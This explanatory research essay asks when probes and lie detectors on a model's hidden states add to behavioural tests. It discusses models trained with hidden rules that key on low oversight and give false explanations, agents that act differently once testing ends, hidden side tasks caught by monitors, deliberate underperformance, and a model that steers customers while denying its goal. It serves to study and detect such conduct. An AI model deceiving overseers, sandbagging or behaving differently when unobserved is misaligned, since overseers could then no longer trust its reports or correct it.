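To see how much internal methods add, they trained 720 copies of a 2-billion-parameter model, each with its own hidden decision rule, such as answering yes if oversight is low and logging is off. Each input listed ten facts, of which the rule used between one and four. A third of the models learned to explain their true rule, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned a false explanation that mentioned only irrelevant facts. Other language models then saw ten of a model's decisions and had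 to predict ninety more.

| Evidence in addition to the ten decisions | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| What the model wrote when asked for its reasons | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| The best internal method | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |

When the explanations were true, asking for them did at least as well as any internal method. When they were false or missing, the best internal method, which estimates how much each part of the input contributes to the decision, added four to five points. It helped more with identifying the facts that mattered, raising the score for that from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100 when there were no explanations.

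Most of the other internal methods gave no reliable benefit. Their output mostly reflected which fact the model was reading and barely reflected whether the decision depended on that fact. The main comparison did not include a trained probe, so it is only indirect evidence about probes.

### The case for looking inside

The new inputs in that study came from the same source as the ten the forecaster had already seen. Forecasting is harder if a model behaves differently once testing is over. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that no finite test of behaviour alone can rule this out.

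A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each output in each situation. Suppose two policies agree in every situation the test includes but differ in some other situation. Any particular test record is then equally likely under both policies, because the tester's choice of questions and the probabilities of the outputs are the same. No way of scoring the record can therefore distinguish them.

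Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with an imaginary agent that has to cross a grid without falling into lava. All 1,000 test layouts have guardrails around the bridge, but only half of the layouts in real use do. An agent that avoids the lava everywhere behaves perfectly in the test, but so does one that follows the safe path when it detects guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut.

How far an agent's behaviour can differ between tests and real use depends on how well it can tell the two apart. If $Z$ is the cue available to the agent and $R$ is whether the situation is a test, the largest possible difference in the probability of any action is

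$$V \le \sqrt{2\, I(Z;R)}$$

If tests and real use are equally common, the guardrails provide 0.216 nats of information about which is which, so the difference in behavior between them can be at most 0.66. The agent that takes shortcuts has a difference of 0.5, because it takes them in half of the real layouts and never in tests. If guardrails were equally common in both, and there were no other cue, the difference would be zero. Evaluators can therefore limit the difference by making their tests more realistic, without looking inside the model.

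The theorem assumes that both policies are possible and does not estimate how likely the dangerous one is. It also does not show that current probes can provide the information that behaviour leaves out. Santos-Grueiro says that establishing whether an internal feature corresponds to robust alignment rather than a superficial heuristic is an open problem. Two models that behave differently outside the test must differ somewhere in their weights, but they may produce the same hidden states on every test input.

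Some practical evidence suggests that looking inside a model helps. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave AI agents ordinary computing tasks, told some of them to also carry out a hidden side task, and compared probes with language models that read only what the agents did. When each method raised false alarms on 1% of innocent steps, the best probe on the largest Qwen model detected 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than the main text-reading monitor did. However, that monitor was not given the agents' initial instructions, while the hidden states could reflect them, so some of the probe's advantage may have come from extra information. An internal method can outperform an ideal reader of the transcript only if it has information that the reader lacks.

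### When a probe finds an answer that the model does not give

Hidden-state evidence should override a model's failures only if four conditions hold:

1. The probe has passed controls suited to the claim.
2. The output scores do not already contain the answer.
3. There are signs that the model uses the information.
4. Someone has identified what kept the answer out of the output.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four conditions under which we could usefully call what a probe finds a belief. The probe's readings should be accurate on facts the model can be expected to know. They should be coherent, so that "the cup is to the right of the dog" gets the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup". The same method of reading should work across subjects, and the model should use the representation in producing its output. They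 treat all four conditions as matters of degree.

Better controls probably cannot rule out a probe that tracks something other than truth, such as whether a claim is easy to verify online, because researchers can check a probe only on settled facts, where such properties nearly always coincide with truth. We are then likely to trust the probe on disputed questions, such as whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct, where nobody can check its readings.

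The condition about output scores keeps researchers from crediting a probe with finding something they could have found without it, as in the cases Villuri and colleagues call miscalibration.

Evidence that a model uses the information in its hidden states has to come from experiments that change its computation. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer wrongly when judging statements as True or False. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state down into simpler features, to list the features most closely aligned with a truth probe and those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Only about 12% of the features on one list were also on the other.

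Removing 16 of the features on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing 16 that were only on the probe's list changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The contrast was weaker (12% against 9%) when the researchers selected features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. When 16 shared features were removed, nearly all the changed answers went from True to False, and the answers did not become more accurate. The shared features affect the output, but the experiment doesn't show that the model uses them to distinguish true statements from false ones.

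*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) reports a sharper contrast in very small models trained to close nested brackets. In a sequence such as ([{}]), each closing bracket has to match the most recent one still open, much as each verb in the cheese sentences has to match the most recent noun still waiting for its verb. A probe could partly recover the number of open brackets from the hidden states, but removing that information did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the attention link between a closing bracket and its partner reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link reduced it by about one point.

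Other experiments in that study suggested that the models did use some of the removed information to direct their attention. A failed attempt to change the output is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one.

Finally, the tester needs to name a cause for the failure, because a probe may not distinguish a suppressed answer from an unused by-product. The cause should pass the four tests for a performance error. A badly placed threshold is a good example, since a tester can measure it, move it and see whether the right answers appear.

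If all four conditions hold, the model's failures are no longer evidence that it lacks the knowledge, though they are still evidence that the model as it stands won't give the right answer. A probe that passes its controls but meets none of the other conditions shows only that the answer is present in the hidden states, which is a good reason to try more prompts.

### When the model succeeds and a probe finds nothing

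A probe's failure to find information seldom outweighs a model's reliably correct answers. For one-word answers, the reason is mathematical. If the model must choose between YES and NO without random sampling, its final hidden state determines the logit margin, and the margin determines the answer. Villuri and colleagues note that the best possible prediction of the correct answer from that state must therefore be at least as good as the best prediction from the model's answer. If the model is reliably right and a probe on that state finds nothing, the probe has missed information that the state contains.

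Probes on earlier layers can also miss information that affects a model's answer. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained an image model, built much like a language model, to count black shapes. It got every test picture right. A probe on the middle-layer hidden states at the shapes' positions recovered the count poorly. But when the researchers copied one of those hidden states from a picture with two shapes to the matching position in a picture with one, the model's answer changed from one to two.

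In the final layers, the probe was more than 90% accurate at the same positions, but copying the hidden states there had no effect. A researcher who relied on probes would have misidentified which layers mattered. The model depended on the middle-layer signal, although that signal was rough, and copying it often gave too low a count when there were more shapes.

A probe may also look for a step that people take but the model does not. Millière and Rathkopf argue against treating the absence of a human-like mechanism as a lack of competence, a mistake they call mechanistic chauvinism. A model that has learned a general method of addition different from the one people use can still add, because its method works on new sums. A model that has memorized a table of sums cannot add in this sense, even if it does well on the sums in the table.

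They reply to the objection that human thought is the only proper standard because it is the only undisputed example of thinking with language. They accept that researchers have to start by looking for capacities like our own, but deny that a capacity must work the way ours does. If addition by definition required a human brain, no computer could add, and no experiment would be relevant to the question.

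This argument is persuasive about whether a model has a capacity, but the human comparison still helps predict how far the capacity extends. When a child can add three-digit numbers by carrying, we expect the child to add four-digit numbers with little trouble, because we know the method. If a model's method is unfamiliar, its success on three-digit sums is a weaker reason to expect success on longer ones, so testers have to try a wider range of sums.

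Wide sampling can also rule out memorization. A table of every sum of two numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries. A table for numbers of up to ten digits would need $10^{20}$, too many for a model to store, so a model that gets a hundred random ten-digit sums right is not looking them up.

Success does not establish competence when it comes from a shortcut, a strategy that works only because some cue happens to accompany the right answer. Santos-Grueiro describes a third agent that can cross the lava only by following guardrails. It passes all 1,000 tests but fails when the guardrails are missing. To expose a shortcut, a tester should change the suspected cue, keep the rest of the task the same, and see whether the model fails. Internal methods may suggest which cue to change, but the resulting failure is behavioural evidence.

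A shortcut also matters only if the claim covers cases where the cue is absent. An agent that relies on guardrails can do what its owner needs if every bridge it will cross has them.

### How much a flagged statement should count

A lie detector's output is hidden-state evidence about one statement, and its weight depends on how common lies are. The detector described earlier caught 94% of one model's false denials and wrongly flagged 3% of another model's honest ones. If lies make up a share $b$ of all statements, the chance that a flagged statement is a lie is

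$$P(\text{lie} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.94\,b}{0.94\,b + 0.03\,(1-b)}$$

For 10,000 statements, this gives:

| Share of statements that are lies | Lies flagged | Honest statements flagged | Chance that a flagged statement is a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94 of 100 | 297 of 9,900 | 24% |
| 10% | 940 of 1,000 | 270 of 9,000 | 78% |
| 50% | 4,700 of 5,000 | 150 of 5,000 | 97% |

The detector is equally good in every row. When lies are rare, there are so many honest statements that even a low false-positive rate produces more false alarms than correct ones. Someone monitoring millions of ordinary conversations is probably in a situation like the top row or worse. An investigator with good reason to suspect a particular model may be closer to the bottom row.

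A second probe's flag may be weaker evidence than the first's, because both probes read the same hidden states and researchers have often trained them on similar examples. If the first probe mistakes nervous-sounding honesty for lying, the second may do the same. Suppose that 1% of statements are lies and both probes have the same error rates. If their mistakes were unrelated, a second flag would raise the chance of a lie from 24% to 91%. If they tended to make the same mistakes, the increase would be smaller.

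Suppose the second probe flags 98% of the lies the first one caught, but also 80% of the honest statements the first one wrongly flagged. A second flag then raises the chance of a lie to only 28%. Training several probes in different directions may not help, since they may all respond to the same confounding feature. A second probe may detect something the first missed, but it cannot add information the hidden states lack. A tool's log, the model's training history or its answers in a different setting would be better confirmation, because their errors are less likely to have the same cause as the first probe's.

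### Three claims

One claim about knowledge concerns the small model that always answered YES. The probe on its hidden states passed several controls. Its AUC was 0.964, compared with 0.759 for a score that counted shared words and 0.642 for a probe on a separate text-reading model. The probe still reached 0.90 when the invalid conclusions used almost exactly the same words as the valid ones.

But the condition about output scores fails, because the logit margin already ranked the conclusions well and a new threshold corrected many of the answers. So the model has a fair ability to recognize valid conclusions in this test, and the printed answers were misleading because of the threshold. The probe isn't needed to show this, and there was no sign that the model uses the further information the probe found.

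A claim that a model can't do a task can fail for the same reason. On the maze task, a 1.7-billion-parameter model correctly identified where the ant had ended up only 52.5% of the time. Its margins had an AUC of 0.799, and moving the threshold raised its accuracy to 70.9%, so it would be wrong to say the model could not do the task at all.

For the smaller model on longer paths, neither the outputs nor the hidden states show much sign of the right answer. If the model succeeded when allowed to write down each position, those successes would outweigh the probe's null result. If the model might be underperforming deliberately, the agreement between outputs and hidden states is weaker evidence that it can't do the task, and an evaluator should also try training it on correct demonstrations.

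Judging whether a model is honest is different from predicting what it will do. A company may want to know whether the model that steers enterprise customers towards Bird Labs will do the same to the company's staff. It can pose as an enterprise customer and ask which chips to rent. If the model recommends Bird Labs in 90 of 100 varied conversations, the company can forecast that it will usually do so in similar ones. The company doesn't have to decide what the model believes to make that forecast.

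The company has to decide whether the model knows about its goal before it can call the model's denial a lie. The recommendations could come from a model that knows about its goal and hides it, or from one that has learned to recommend Bird Labs without knowing that it does so. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that has harmful goals but is too little aware of them to report them, even if it is honest. Another hundred recommendations would not show which explanation is correct. The company would need separate evidence about what the model believes, and Cooney and colleagues do not claim that any one kind is sufficient.

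The claim should also specify whose belief it concerns. Smolin and Wilder describe three candidates: the underlying model, the model in one conversation, and the model while it plays a particular character. If the model plays different characters with a free user and an enterprise customer, a low lie detector score with the free user does not conflict with a high score with the enterprise customer.

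Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors, matching these two kinds of claim. The weaker hope is that detectors will help catch bad conduct, and responding to something correlated with lying is enough for that. The stronger hope is that they will justify claims about belief with, say, 95% confidence. In June 2026 they judged that detectors were far from meeting the stronger hope. Even with the better error rates used above, a flagged statement is 95% likely to be a lie only if it was already about 38% likely to be one before the flag. That calculation also assumes that the error rates hold for the model under investigation.

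Evidence about belief can still improve a forecast, especially in untested situations. Cooney and colleagues point out that a single dangerous action may be a mistake unlikely to recur, but evidence that the model also held a harmful goal gives more reason to expect further attempts. The company's hundred conversations support a forecast about enterprise customers, but they are much weaker evidence about what the model would do for a kind of customer the company never thought to imitate.
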